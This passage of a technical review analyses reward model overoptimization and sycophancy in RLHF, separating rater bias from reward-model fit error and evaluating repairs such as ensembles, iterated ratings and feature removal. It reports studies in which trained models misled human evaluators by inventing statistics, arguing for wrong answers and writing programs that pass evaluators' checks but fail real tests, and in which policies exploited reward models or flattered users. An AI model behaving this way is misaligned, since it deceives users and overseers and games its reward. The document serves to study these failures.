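Tracking approval is expensive because every checkpoint needs new ratings. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) avoided this cost by replacing the raters with a "gold" reward model, the six-billion-parameter one from InstructGPT. They used it to label 100,000 comparisons, marking the response with the higher gold score as preferred. They trained "proxy" reward models, with between 3 million and 3 billion parameters, on 90,000 of these comparisons. They then optimised responses against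 a proxy and measured the gold scores.

They optimised in two ways. One was reinforcement learning. The other was best-of-$n$ sampling, which draws $n$ responses from an unchanged policy and keeps the one with the highest proxy score. With both methods the gold score rose at first and then fell, while the proxy score went on rising. If $D$ is the square root of the KL divergence from the starting policy, the gold scores followed

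$$R_{\text{best-of-}n} = D\,(a - bD), \qquad R_{\text{RL}} = D\,(a - b\ln D),$$

where $a$ and $b$ depend on the method, the size of the proxy and the amount of data. For best-of-$n$, the gold score peaks at $D = a/2b$ and is back at its starting level at twice that distance. Beyond that point, the proxy's favourite is worse on average than a response picked at random. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ curve using values of $n$ up to 1,000, then tested it successfully up to 60,000.

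All of this divergence is fit error by construction, because the proxy has to predict the gold model's choices and the experiment contains no further standard by which those choices could be wrong. The gold model also gives each response a single score, so the form of the reward doesn't cause the divergence either. As expected of fit error, larger proxies and more comparisons both reduced it. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the proxies barely beat chance. The gap between proxy and gold scores was almost the same for policies of 1.2 and 6 billion parameters, so the larger policy did not exploit the proxy more.

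The fall in the gold score also says something about the kind of fit error. Suppose that the proxy score is the gold score plus independent noise, and that both are normally distributed. Choosing responses with high proxy scores then selects partly for noise, and the expected gain in gold score is only a fraction of the gain in proxy score:

$$\frac{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold})}{\mathrm{Var}(\text{gold}) + \mathrm{Var}(\text{noise})}.$$

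If the two variances are equal, half of the apparent gain is real. The real fraction is never negative, so this kind of noise can slow the improvement but can't reverse it. Gao and colleagues attribute the reversal mainly to responses outside the proxy's training data, where a pattern such as "longer is better" stops holding.

They also state that their setup leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) has the same restriction. It uses a newer 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies of 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, with the number of comparisons $M$ ranging from 600 to 300,000. A curve based on $\sqrt{\log M}$ fitted well across proxy sizes, levels of label noise and optimisation methods. That term grows by only 40% as $M$ grows 500-fold.

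### When people approve of wrong answers

In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) measured approval by asking real people, and correctness by using answer keys and unit tests. In one task, a model answered a two-choice question about a passage of roughly 5,000 tokens and argued for its answer. In the other, a model wrote programs to solve algorithmic problems. Both models had seven billion parameters.

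The researchers trained the question-answering model on two different rewards, one from a reward model trained on Chatbot Arena votes and the other from a reward model trained on people's judgments of similar answers and arguments. For programming, they had too few human judgments to train a reward model. They had noticed that evaluators usually try a program on two or three simple inputs, so they rewarded any program that passed the two easiest unit tests.

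Thirty-five people then had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students had ten minutes to judge each program. Approval in this study is the share of outputs the evaluators thought were correct.

| | Questions, Arena reward | Questions, task-specific reward | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in approval (points) | +9.4 | +6.0 | +14.3 |
| Wrong outputs approved, before training | 46.7% | 41.0% | 29.6% |
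| Wrong outputs approved, after | 70.2% | 65.1% | 47.9% |
| Evaluators' error rate, before | 40.8% | 42.9% | 31.3% |
| Evaluators' error rate, after | 48.2% | 58.5% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely improved in any of the three cases. With the task-specific reward, the evaluators ended up less accurate than chance.

The trained question-answering model invented more convincing evidence, such as statistics. It also argued consistently for wrong answers, where the starting model had sometimes contradicted itself. The programs became harder to read, so evaluators had to rely more on their own tests. One of these programs passed every test its evaluator tried but only 26.8% of the benchmark's tests. The starting model's program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the benchmark's tests but failed the evaluator's first test.

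Reinforcement learning alone did not cause this. When Wen and colleagues rewarded correctness directly, correctness improved, and evaluators' approval of wrong outputs rose far less than it did under the imperfect rewards.

Approval rose but correctness did not, a pattern that counts as rater bias under the three-measure test. The evaluators clearly erred in a consistent direction, but it is less clear that the reward models had learned the error from raters. Arena voters had judged ordinary chatbot answers, not arguments about long passages. The people who produced the task-specific labels had no time limit, whereas the evaluators had three minutes for a passage that takes most people about 15 minutes to read. Either reward model might have scored confident arguments too highly because of a fit error, and the hurried evaluators might have overvalued them too. Testing whether the error came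 from the original raters would require them to judge the trained model's answers under the original conditions.

The programming result is easier to interpret, because the researchers wrote the reward to imitate a habit of the evaluators. This reward correlated with evaluators' verdicts at 0.59, compared with 0.63 between one evaluator's verdicts and another's, and 0.49 between true correctness and evaluators' verdicts. Optimising for what evaluators check produced incorrect programs that passed their checks. The result doesn't show how well a learned reward model would have copied the habit.

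### Do raters reward agreement?

A sycophantic model endorses what a user believes even when the user is wrong. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) looked for the cause in the raters' labels. They used GPT-4 to compare 15,000 pairs of responses from the helpfulness part of HH-RLHF on 23 features, such as which response was more truthful or better matched the user's beliefs. A logistic regression on these features predicted raters' choices on new pairs with 71.3% accuracy, about as well as a 52-billion-parameter reward model trained on the same data.

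Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the strongest predictors of whether a response won. Truthfulness also helped. The effects were modest, since no single feature changed the chance of winning by more than about 6 percentage points.

A reward model's fit error can't explain this finding, because the analysis used only the labels. But users are often right, and preferring a response that agrees with a true statement isn't bias. To separate this from a preference for agreement with false claims, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026), in *From Preference Data to Personalization*, had a language model grade about 42,000 examples from three datasets for the validity of the user's claims and for how far each response agreed with them. The table gives the share of pairs in which the preferred response agreed more, minus the share in which it agreed less, in percentage points.

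| | HH-RLHF | Chatbot Arena | Community Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| All claims | +10.6 | +8.6 | +1.5 |
| Valid factual claims | +14.5 | +14.2 | +4.1 |
| Invalid moral or interpersonal claims | +3.4 | +23.4 | −2.3 |
| Inappropriate agreement only | +2.3 | +2.0 | +0.1 |

The last row counts agreement only where the grader thought the user needed correcting. By that measure, raters' bias toward sycophancy is small in two datasets and almost absent in the third. Arena voters who made invalid moral claims are a striking exception. The small figures may be underestimates, because random grading mistakes would shrink any real difference, and the three language models tried as graders agreed only moderately about which responses were inappropriate (kappas of 0.39 to 0.52).

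These results suggest that sycophancy can arise without rater bias. Suppose users are right 80% of the time, and raters choose the agreeing response in 70% of pairs when the user is right and 20% when the user is wrong. A reward model that can't check the claims will learn only that agreement wins 60% of the time, so it will score agreement 0.405 higher whether or not the user is right. On false claims, the raters' log-odds are −1.39, so the fit error is +1.79. Starting from even odds at $\beta = 5$, optimising a reward that matched the raters would cut agreement with false claims to 0.1%, whereas optimising this reward model would raise it to 88%.

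Bhattacharjee and colleagues mention that labels which rightly favour agreement with valid claims could teach a model to favour agreement in general. They trained no models on these labels, so the study doesn't show how often this happens.

### People and a reward model on the same falsehoods

Sharma and colleagues also compared people with the reward model that Anthropic used to train Claude 2, its 2023 chatbot. They collected 266 misconceptions and wrote prompts in which a user states one and asks for a comment. The reward model scored a persuasive, sycophantic answer above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored a correction with an explanation above the sycophantic answer, but on the hardest misconceptions the sycophantic answer still scored higher 45% of the time.

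Five crowdworkers compared each sycophantic answer with a correction that included an explanation. They too usually preferred the correction, but less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They never saw the corrections without explanations, so there is no human figure to compare with the 95%. Human raters might also dislike an answer that says only that the user is wrong.

The similar pattern suggests that the reward model shared a weakness with people, but the test was especially hard for reward models because of how the researchers chose the sycophantic answers. For each one, they took the answer that an earlier reward model scored highest out of 4,096 attempts, a method that tends to find answers that exploit reward models' mistakes. The crowdworkers had no internet access and were not the users who held the misconceptions.

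In another test, the researchers inserted a request for truthful answers, and the assistant's agreement to it, before the dialogue that the Claude 2 reward model scored. The responses that the same network then scored highest were less sycophantic. It could therefore distinguish many of the falsehoods from true answers, but its ordinary scores gave that distinction too little weight. That weighting could have come from raters who cared too little about truth, or from labels that could usually be predicted without detecting a user's mistake.

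Optimising against this reward model had mixed effects. When Sharma and colleagues used it to pick the best of up to 32 responses, the assistant accepted fewer wrong answers suggested by users and repeated fewer of their mistakes. During reinforcement learning, however, Claude 2 became more likely to repeat users' mistakes and to praise work because the user liked it. Some sycophancy was already present when reinforcement learning began, so pretraining or the demonstration answers probably contributed.

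### When training increases agreement

Shapira and colleagues give an exact condition for when optimisation makes a model more sycophantic. Take a prompt in which the user states a false belief, and let $A$ be 1 if a response endorses the belief and 0 if it corrects it. At the exact optimum, training multiplies each response's probability by $e^{\beta r}$ and rescales, so the new average of $A$ is $\mathbb{E}[A e^{\beta r}]/\mathbb{E}[e^{\beta r}]$, with both averages taken over the starting model's responses. Subtracting the old average gives

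$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi^*}[A] - \mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}[A] \;=\; \frac{\mathrm{Cov}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big(A,\, e^{\beta r}\big)}{\mathbb{E}_{\pi_{\text{base}}}\big[e^{\beta r}\big]}.$$

Sycophancy increases exactly when this covariance is positive, that is, when agreement and high values of $e^{\beta r}$ tend to occur together among the starting model's responses. If the starting model never endorses a particular falsehood, the covariance is zero, and the model still never endorses it after training to this ideal optimum. A similar formula holds for best-of-$n$ sampling, with the response's rank by reward in place of $e^{\beta r}$.

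When $\beta$ is small, sycophancy rises if agreeing responses have a higher average reward than correcting ones. When $\beta$ is large, a few very high-scoring responses can decide the outcome. Suppose every correction scores 1, while 90% of agreeing responses score 0 and 10% score 3, for an average of 0.3. If the starting model agrees half the time, training at $\beta = 0.5$ reduces agreement to 45%, but training at $\beta = 3$ raises it to 98%. A developer who checks only average scores would expect training to reduce agreement at either setting.

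The theorem applies to any behaviour and any reward, whether the reward favours the behaviour because the raters were biased or because the reward model fit their ratings poorly. Amplification of a behaviour is therefore not evidence for either cause.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues did control the source in their experiment. They trained a small Llama model on rewards from an AI judge that followed written rubrics. For each of 20 values, such as supportiveness, one rubric emphasised the value and another its opposite. The rubric for social harmony rewarded responses that "avoid contentious corrections even when the user is factually wrong". After 10 training steps, models trained on rubrics emphasising the values agreed inappropriately 0.3 percentage points more often than those trained on the opposite rubrics. After 1,000 steps, the gap was 3.0 points.

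The judge scored every response directly, so the models were responding to its instructions rather than to a reward model's approximation of them. The researchers chose these values because they seemed likely to reward agreement. Randomly chosen values increased sycophancy in some cases and reduced it in others.

### From raters' choices to the reward

Shapira and colleagues then ask when raters' choices produce a reward that favours agreement. They look at mixed pairs, in which one response $y_1$ endorses the user's false belief and the other, $y_0$, corrects it. If $P(y_1 \succ y_0)$ is the share of raters who would choose the endorsement, the mixed-pair bias statistic is the average log-odds of that choice:

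$$B(x) = \mathbb{E}_{y_1,\,y_0}\left[\ln \frac{P(y_1 \succ y_0)}{1 - P(y_1 \succ y_0)}\right].$$

Let $\Delta$ be the average reward of endorsements minus the average reward of corrections. If the choices follow the Bradley-Terry model and the reward is population-optimal, $\Delta$ equals $B$. In that case, light training increases sycophancy if $B$ is positive.

Endorsements can win most comparisons and still have a negative $B$, because a few heavy losses can outweigh many narrow wins. If nine in ten endorsements win 60% of their comparisons and the rest are so crude that they win 1%, endorsements win 54% overall, but $B$ is −0.09.

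The statistic can also miss a large rater bias, because it is zero when raters are indifferent between truth and falsehood. If raters choose the false answer 40% of the time and careful experts would do so 5% of the time, $B$ is −0.41. A reward that matches the raters then makes the model less sycophantic, but the raters' bias still reduces how much honesty the model learns.

Real choices may violate Bradley-Terry, and for that case Shapira and colleagues prove a bound:

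$$\Delta \;\ge\; B - \frac{\varepsilon}{\delta(1-\delta)}.$$

Here $\varepsilon$ is the average gap between actual and predicted choice rates on mixed pairs, and those rates all lie between $\delta$ and $1-\delta$. Even small prediction errors can void the bound's guarantee that $\Delta$ is positive. If $\delta$ is 0.1 and raters choose the endorsement 60% of the time in every mixed pair, $B$ is 0.405, and the guarantee holds only if the predictions are off by less than 3.6 percentage points on average. In the simulation by Pukdee and colleagues, predictions for the population that violated Bradley-Terry were off by more than that even with the largest sample. Shapira and colleagues construct a case with four responses in which $B$ is +0.32 but the best-fitting reward has a $\Delta$ of −0.07.

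The proof of the bound never uses the assumption that the reward is the best possible fit, so it also covers imperfectly trained reward models. For those, a simpler and exact relation is more useful. Each reward difference $\hat d$ is the sum of the raters' log-odds $h$ and the fit error $\hat d - h$. Averaging over mixed pairs gives

$$\Delta = B + F,$$

where $F$ is the average fit error on those pairs. A reward model can favour endorsements because its raters do, or because a positive $F$ outweighs a negative $B$. The reward model that couldn't check users' claims had a $B$ of −1.39 and an $F$ of +1.79 on false claims.

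### Reward models that favour the false answer

To measure how often rewards favour agreement, Shapira and colleagues took questions from factual benchmarks and added pressure from the user. In some prompts the user tentatively suggested an answer, and in others the user challenged the model's first answer with "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 responses when instructed to support the user and 64 when instructed to be accurate. Three public reward models trained on human comparisons, with 0.4 billion to 7 billion parameters, then scored the responses.

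The corrective responses had the higher average score on most prompts, but the supportive responses scored higher on roughly 30% to 40% of them. This share was similar for all three reward models and across benchmarks.

They next tested whether this tilt predicts the effect of optimisation. They divided the prompts by the sign of the tilt, had a different language model answer each one $n$ times, and kept the answer with the highest reward. As $n$ grew, sycophantic answers became more common on prompts with a positive tilt and less common on those with a negative tilt. The test shows that a tilt measured on one model's responses carried over to another's, although the direction of the effect is not surprising, because the same reward model both measured the tilt and chose the answers. The second model was also more sycophantic after RLHF than before.

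The 30% to 40% figure is rough. The researchers did not control for tone or length, and a model told to support the user may write more warmly or at a different length. Their prompts also include a template in which the user's suggested answer is correct. If those prompts counted toward the total, some of the measured tilt was a preference for accuracy. One of the printed examples asks for the model's favourite colour, so there is no false belief to correct.

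### Preferences or reward modelling

Shapira and colleagues conclude that sycophancy is "a feature of the preference distribution" and not a failure of reward modelling. Neither their theory nor their experiments establish this. The theory concerns the population-optimal reward, whose only fit error comes from the form of the model, so it can't show that fit error is unimportant in practice. In the experiments, they measured $\Delta$ for public reward models but did not ask the raters behind those models, or similar raters, to compare the same responses. Without $B$, we can't tell how much of the tilt came from people.

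The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run. Researchers could show a sample of the supportive and corrective responses to raters who resemble the original ones and work under the same instructions. If these raters also preferred the supportive responses on the prompts with a positive tilt, the conclusion would hold for those prompts. A preference for the corrections would mean that the error lay in the reward models.

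The evidence so far supports the weaker claim that some raters reward agreement with people who are wrong, and that strong optimisation can turn a small reward for agreement into frequent sycophancy. Direct measurements of labels find a bias that is mostly small and varies with the dataset, so fit error could still explain much of the sycophancy. Comparisons of people with reward models don't settle how much each contributes either. On edited pairs, people and reward models chose the flattering version about equally often, but frequently on different pairs.

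A finished model's behaviour is an especially poor guide to whether reward model error or rater bias caused its sycophancy, because sycophancy also depends on the prompt. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that putting a one-paragraph profile of the user before the question increased inappropriate agreement by an average of 7.0 percentage points across 14 models, with no change to any reward.

The best-known case in a deployed product has the same ambiguity. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model then behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it because it was sycophantic. According to Shapira and colleagues' summary, OpenAI's explanation was that post-training had given too much weight to short-term preference signals. An answer can please a user at first but serve them badly later. If the standard is the user's considered interest, that gap is rater bias, even when every user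 reports their reaction accurately. The explanation is plausible, but it doesn't rule out fit error. Ruling that out would require comparing the reward the update earned with how much users actually liked its answers.

Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people who rate answers to their own prompts reward agreement more than independent raters do, though they did not test this. Someone who states a misconception usually believes it and will tend to prefer a response that agrees, while an independent rater is less likely to share the belief. The figures from Bhattacharjee and colleagues fit the conjecture in one respect, since Arena voters, who judge answers to their own prompts, strongly favoured agreement with invalid moral claims. But the overall preference for agreement was slightly weaker in Arena than in HH-RLHF, and the datasets differ in their topics, responses and instructions.

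A proper test would have both the person who wrote the prompt and several strangers label each pair, then compare the two values of $B$. Because the test uses only labels, a reward model's fit error could not affect the result.

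## Correcting a reward model that misrepresents its raters

When tests find fit error, the task is to bring the reward difference $\hat d$ closer to the raters' log-odds $h$, even if the developer disapproves of what the raters chose. The right repair depends on the cause, which may be small samples, shortcuts, unfamiliar responses, or rater choices that don't fit a single score per response. In that last case, more data won't help, and the developer needs a model that scores pairs or predicts a spread of rewards.

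### More ratings, and of which pairs

More ratings reduce the part of fit error that comes from a small sample and also weaken values inherited from the base model, but the second effect is slow. Christian and colleagues needed roughly 100,000 pairs to largely remove the difference between a Llama-based and a Gemma-based reward model, so trying another base model may be cheaper than collecting more ratings.

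The choice of pairs matters more than their number when correcting a shortcut. In the earlier example, raters didn't care about length, but a network could predict their choices fairly well from length because the more informative answer was longer in 80% of pairs. If the developer instead selects pairs so that the more informative answer is longer in only half of them, length no longer helps predict the raters' choices, and the network has to learn to recognise informativeness.

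The developer should do this balancing before anyone rates the pairs. Singhal and colleagues balanced afterwards, by discarding rated pairs until longer and shorter responses had won equally often. That also removes any real preference the raters have for length. If the developer balances the pairs first, raters who prefer length will still choose the longer response more often, and the reward model can learn that preference.

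### Fresh ratings of the current policy's responses

As training moves the policy away from the responses people rated, the reward model has to extrapolate. In iterated RLHF, developers pause training, sample pairs of responses from the current policy, ask raters to compare them, retrain the reward model and resume training the policy. If the policy has begun to pad its answers in a way raters dislike, the new pairs will contain that padding and the raters can mark it down.

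Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) ran four rounds of this process in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*. A reward model with seven billion parameters simulated the raters and labelled pairs for 1,000 instructions in each round. The reward models trained on its labels had 70 or 160 million parameters, and the policy had 410 million. Over the rounds, the policy's score from the simulated rater rose and overoptimisation fell. Most versions of the method gained little after the third round, and all of them still showed a small amount of overoptimisation after the fourth.

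Training each new reward model on the ratings from every round worked much better than using only the latest ratings or a sample of fixed size. This may be because a model trained only on recent pairs lacks the evidence against earlier policies' mistakes, so the next policy can return to them. But pooling also gives the reward model four times as much data by the last round. Researchers could separate the effect of fresh ratings from that of more ratings by comparing the pooled data with the same number of ratings of the original policy's responses.

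A better reward model doesn't automatically undo what the policy has already learned. Wolf and colleagues found that restarting the policy from its original version in each round was reliable but limited how far the policy could improve. Policies that kept their earlier training often failed to recover from overoptimisation that occurred in the first rounds.

The simulated rater's choices were correct by definition, so the experiment tests only the repair of fit error. With real raters who like flattery, each round would produce more flattering responses for them to compare, and they would keep choosing those responses. The reward model would get better at predicting their choices, but the policy would still flatter them.

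### Ensembles and the errors that all members share

Reward models trained on the same labels with different random seeds make somewhat different mistakes, especially on responses unlike those in the training data. An ensemble combines the scores of several such models so that these mistakes partly cancel. Developers can use the mean or median score, or subtract the standard deviation from the mean so that a response scores lower when the models' scores vary more.

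Taking the median requires an extra step in training. Adding a constant to all of a member's scores for a prompt does not change its loss, so the members' raw scores are not comparable. Eisenstein and colleagues solved this by adding a small penalty that pulls the sum of the two scores in each training pair toward zero.

They compared ensembles of five reward models from different pretraining runs with ensembles whose members shared a pretraining run and differed only in later training. Both kinds beat single reward models, and the ensembles with different pretraining runs did best. That fits their finding that reward models disagree partly because of differences in pretraining.

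How much an ensemble helps depends on how similar its members' errors are. Suppose each member's error has variance $\sigma^2$ and the errors of any two members have correlation $\rho$. The variance of the average error of $n$ members is

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{n}\right).$$

If $\rho$ is 0.5, averaging five models cuts the typical error by 23%. Averaging infinitely many would cut it by only 29%, because the shared part of the error never cancels.

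*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment* (2026) proves a similar result for the policy. If the ensemble members' errors average out to zero, the policy's true reward approaches the best achievable value as the number of members $n$ grows, and the gap shrinks in proportion to $1/\sqrt{n}$. If the members share a bias, adding more of them brings the policy closer to the one that is optimal for the biased reward.

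Penalising disagreement doesn't solve this problem. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) points out that disagreement gives information about errors specific to individual judges but not about an error they all share. If five reward models each overvalue padding by exactly 0.7, the standard deviation of their scores is no higher for a padded answer than for a plain one, and the penalty has no effect. Eisenstein and colleagues give a real example in which every reward model in the ensemble gave a high score to a wordy reply that didn't answer the user. Their policies also learned to write summaries that were too short when rewarded for factual consistency and too long when rewarded for general quality.

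*Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation* (2026) found the same limit with language models as judges of solutions to school mathematics problems. Accuracy improved at first, but late in training it fell while the combined reward of several judges kept rising, as had also happened with a single judge. The policy was evidently exploiting weaknesses that the judges shared, although these judges had not learned from human ratings.

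When all the reward models in an ensemble learn from the same ratings, rater bias is one of the errors they share, so their agreement is not evidence that the ratings were sound.

### Retraining on edited pairs

Developers can also train the reward model on edited pairs. If it has learned to reward jargon because jargon often accompanied good answers, they can add pairs in which the response with jargon loses.

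Bharadwaj and colleagues did this for the five features they had tested. For each feature, they took pairs from the Skywork collection in which neither response showed it and had GPT-4o rewrite the rejected response to add it. They paired the rewritten response with the original chosen one, which they kept marked as the winner without collecting new ratings. They then trained the reward models further on these pairs, mixed with ordinary pairs from Chatbot Arena to keep the training data from becoming too unusual.

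Across the five features, the share of pairs on which the reward models conflicted with the human majority fell from 39.4% to 32.5%. The average gap in skew between the models and people fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on RewardBench hardly changed. Although the average gap shrank, two of the features got worse.

| Feature | How often reward models chose it before retraining | Change in conflict rate (points) |
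|---|---|---|
| Vagueness | Much more often than people | −22.8 |
| Jargon | Much more often than people | −17.1 |
| Length | More often than people | −3.4 |
| Sycophancy | Slightly less often than people | +3.8 |
| Structure | About as often as people | +4.7 |

The retraining helped where the reward models had favoured a feature more than people did. The models had already matched people on structure, so adding pairs in which the structured response always lost pushed them away from people's preferences, and conflict rose from 12.6% to 17.3%. The models had favoured sycophancy slightly less than people did, and the retraining widened that gap. Bharadwaj and colleagues call this overcorrection.

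The last three changes in the table are only a few points, measured on about 100 pairs per feature, so they may be partly due to chance. The conflict rate for sycophancy is also a weak measure, because the human panels were so divided. The result for structure shows more clearly that a developer who assumes a preference for lists is a fault of the reward model, and trains it away without asking raters, can create fit error where there was little.

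That developer might still like the result. If the standard calls for prose more often than raters prefer it, a reward model that ranks lists lower than its raters do may be closer to the standard. In that case the developer is overruling the raters, and should do so deliberately and judge the outcome against the standard.

Even when the diagnosis is right, this method's labels are too extreme. If raters choose the padded version of an answer a third of the time, its reward should be 0.69 lower than the original's. Training pairs in which the padded version always loses can push it much lower. Asking raters to label a sample of the edited pairs would give the model a rate to match. It would also avoid another possible problem. GPT-4o rewrote the losing response in every added pair, so the model could learn to mark down GPT-4o's rewriting style. The test wouldn't reveal this, because GPT-4o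 rewrote both responses in each test pair.

### Removing a feature inside the reward model

Fein and colleagues developed a correction that needs no retraining. They first looked for biases in five reward models, of which four were near the top of the RewardBench 2 leaderboard and the fifth was an older model based on DeBERTa. Besides the problems with length described earlier, they found four others:

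- **Uncertainty.** All five models preferred a wrong answer stated directly to the same wrong answer with a hedge such as "I'm not entirely sure". Adding a hedge to the correct answer cut accuracy by an average of 22.6%.
- **Position.** Each model favoured some positions in a list of answer options over others, with deviations of 2% to 28%.
- **Sycophancy.** On questions that a model could otherwise answer, it still favoured a wrong answer that the user had suggested between 24% and 63% of the time.
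- **Writing style.** Rewards correlated weakly with how typical a response was of particular language models. The average correlation was about 0.1 in size, and some reached 0.2 to 0.4.

To correct a bias, the researchers used the list of numbers that the network computes just before it produces a score, written $\mathbf h$. They averaged this list over responses with the feature and over matching responses without it. The difference between the averages, scaled to length one, gives a direction $\mathbf p$ that represents the feature. They then removed some or all of the response's component along that direction:

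$$\mathbf h_{\text{new}} = \mathbf h - \alpha\,(\mathbf p \cdot \mathbf h)\,\mathbf p.$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the correction, and $\alpha = 1$ removes the component completely. If the final score is a weighted sum $\mathbf w \cdot \mathbf h$, the correction lowers it by $\alpha\,(\mathbf p \cdot \mathbf h)(\mathbf w \cdot \mathbf p)$. The factor $\mathbf w \cdot \mathbf p$ measures how much the score depends on the feature. It is positive if the model rewards length and negative if it penalises length, so the same procedure can correct both the older model's bias toward long answers and some newer models' bias against them.

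For example, let $\mathbf h$ have two components, length and content, with weights of 0.5 and 1. A long answer with components (3, 2) scores 3.5, and a short one with components (1, 2) scores 2.5. Removing the length component gives both a score of 2.

Fein and colleagues call length, uncertainty and position low-complexity biases, because removing one or a few directions reduced them substantially. They call sycophancy and sensitivity to writing style high-complexity. Removing a direction for agreement with the user made the models less likely to favour wrong suggestions, but the models also became less likely to favour correct ones, or got worse in other ways. The network's representation of agreement apparently overlaps with useful information about the answer.

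The corrections had little effect on general accuracy. The average on RewardBench 2 was 70.1% before any correction, 69.3% after the length correction and 70.1% after the uncertainty correction. When the researchers used the reward models to pick the best of 64 responses, the length correction reduced the average correlation between reward and length from 0.10 to 0.04. Four of the five models then picked better responses, according to an AI judge that adjusts for length, and one picked worse ones. On mathematics problems, average accuracy rose from 62.1% to 62.8%. *Reward Bias Substitution*, which shares three authors with the earlier paper, shows that the whole gain came from the DeBERTa model, which rose from 32.8% to 36.4%.

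The best strength also varies between models. Another test measured the correlation between a reward model's preference for high stated confidence and its ability to answer the question correctly. For one Qwen-based model, the correlation rose from 0.18 to 0.39 at full strength. For a Llama-based model, it fell from 0.35 to 0.13 at full strength and stayed at 0.35 at half strength.

Fein and colleagues used correctness as their standard and did not ask raters what they preferred, so the method isn't strictly a repair of fit error. At full strength, it is meant to remove the feature's effect on the reward. In the worked example, raters choose the longer of two equally accurate answers 60% of the time, and the reward model implies 75%. A complete correction would bring the model to 50%, changing the fit error from +0.69 to −0.41. To match the raters, the developer would have to remove only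 about 63% of the effect, and would need ratings to calculate that percentage.

In this example, ignoring length is still better than copying the raters. The expert panel chose the longer answer 40% of the time, so the total error falls from 1.50 to 0.41 if the model ignores length, but only to 0.81 if it matches its raters exactly.

### When training pressure moves to another feature

Making a reward model less dependent on one feature can cause the policy to exploit another. *Reward Bias Substitution* names this problem and demonstrates it with a simple length penalty. The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Llama model on scores from a leading public reward model, minus a penalty of $\lambda$ points for every 100 tokens. They trained four policies at each of three values of $\lambda$.

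| | No penalty | $\lambda = 4$ | $\lambda = 8$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average response length (tokens) | 204 | 188 | 170 |
| Accuracy on trivia questions | 56% | 52% | 41% |
| Average confidence that the policy stated | 80% | 82% | 84% |
| Accuracy on multiple-choice questions | 61% | 61% | 62% |

The penalty shortened responses as intended, but the policy answered fewer trivia questions correctly and stated more confidence in its answers. Its confidence also predicted less well whether it was right. Policies trained without the penalty had about the same accuracy and confidence as the original model, so reinforcement learning alone did not cause the change. Multiple-choice accuracy and sycophancy did not change significantly, so a developer who checked only those would have missed these problems.

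The proposed explanation is that the penalty discourages hedging. A 20-token hedge loses 1.6 points at $\lambda = 8$, and reward models tend to score confident answers higher anyway. This is plausible, but confidence rose by only four points while accuracy fell by 15, and the researchers didn't measure whether those higher scores caused the change. The four policies at $\lambda = 8$ also varied a lot, with a 95% confidence interval for trivia accuracy of 29% to 52%. The experiment is stronger evidence that a successful length penalty can do harm elsewhere than that it shifts optimization pressure to confidence in particular.

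### Why a fixed test set can't certify a repair

Developers usually test a repaired reward model on a fixed set of responses. *Reward Bias Substitution* proves that such a test can't distinguish a successful repair from one that overcorrects or shifts the problem to another feature, even if the test includes every response's true reward.

The proof describes each response by three numbers, which we can think of as length, confidence and quality. The true reward is quality alone, but the learned reward is the sum of all three. The repair removes length from the sum. Among the starting policy's responses, each number has a normal distribution with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, and confidence and quality are uncorrelated. Let $\rho_{LC}$ be the correlation of length with confidence and $\rho_{LQ}$ its correlation with quality. With $\beta$ again standing for optimisation pressure, the repair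 changes the trained policy's average confidence and quality by

$$\Delta_{\text{confidence}} = -\beta\,\rho_{LC}, \qquad \Delta_{\text{quality}} = -\beta\,\rho_{LQ}.$$

Before the repair, rewarding length also reinforced any traits that came with it. If longer responses tended to be less confident, the reward for length also lowered confidence, and removing that reward lets confidence rise.

| $\rho_{LC}$ | $\rho_{LQ}$ | Change in confidence | Change in quality | Result |
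|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −0.5 | None | $+0.5\beta$ | Success |
| −0.5 | +0.1 | $+0.5\beta$ | $-0.1\beta$ | Substitution |
| 0 | +0.5 | None | $-0.5\beta$ | Overcorrection |

The three rows differ only in the starting policy. They share the same test set, true reward and learned rewards before and after the repair, so every score on the test set is also the same. The paper's example of substitution has a positive $\rho_{LC}$, which makes confidence fall. Its definition of redirection includes any change in another unwanted feature, even a fall that developers might welcome.

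The proof holds only if the test responses differ from those of the starting policy. If they come from that policy, a developer who knows $\beta$ can estimate what training will do by reweighting them by $e^{\beta r}$. The estimate becomes unreliable when the trained policy often produces responses that the starting policy rarely produces.

One published correction for length estimates how reward varies with length over many prompts and subtracts that trend from the scores. *Reward Bias Substitution* tested it on five reward models. The average absolute correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037 across all prompts but rose slightly, from 0.103 to 0.116, among responses to the same prompt. The second correlation is the relevant one for training and best-of-$n$ selection, which compare responses to the same prompt.

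The paper also reviews 30 works on correcting biases in preference learning and finds that none reported enough evidence to show that it had removed a bias without shifting it. In five, the measure of true quality fell in at least one setting, although the evidence for two of these comes from the paper's own tests. Twelve reported better policies but didn't track enough other features, and the remaining 13 were undetermined. Few researchers had looked for substitution, so these results don't show that most of the corrections failed.

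Developers should test the repaired reward by using it for best-of-$n$ selection or a short training run, starting from at least two different policies. They should compare the results with those from the unrepaired reward, using a measure of quality that doesn't depend on either reward. They should also track length, confidence and sycophancy, regardless of which one they meant to correct. They should report the spread of scores before and after the repair, because doubling every reward gap has the same effect on training as halving the KL penalty coefficient $\beta$, and ranking accuracy can't detect it.

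If quality falls, the developer can try weaker versions of the correction. If a weaker version improves quality, the full correction went too far. If none does, the feature probably carried useful information about quality.

A developer who wants to repair fit error also needs the original raters, or similar ones, to compare responses from the policies trained with the old and new rewards. An answer key can show that a policy has become more accurate, but not that its reward now matches the raters' choices.

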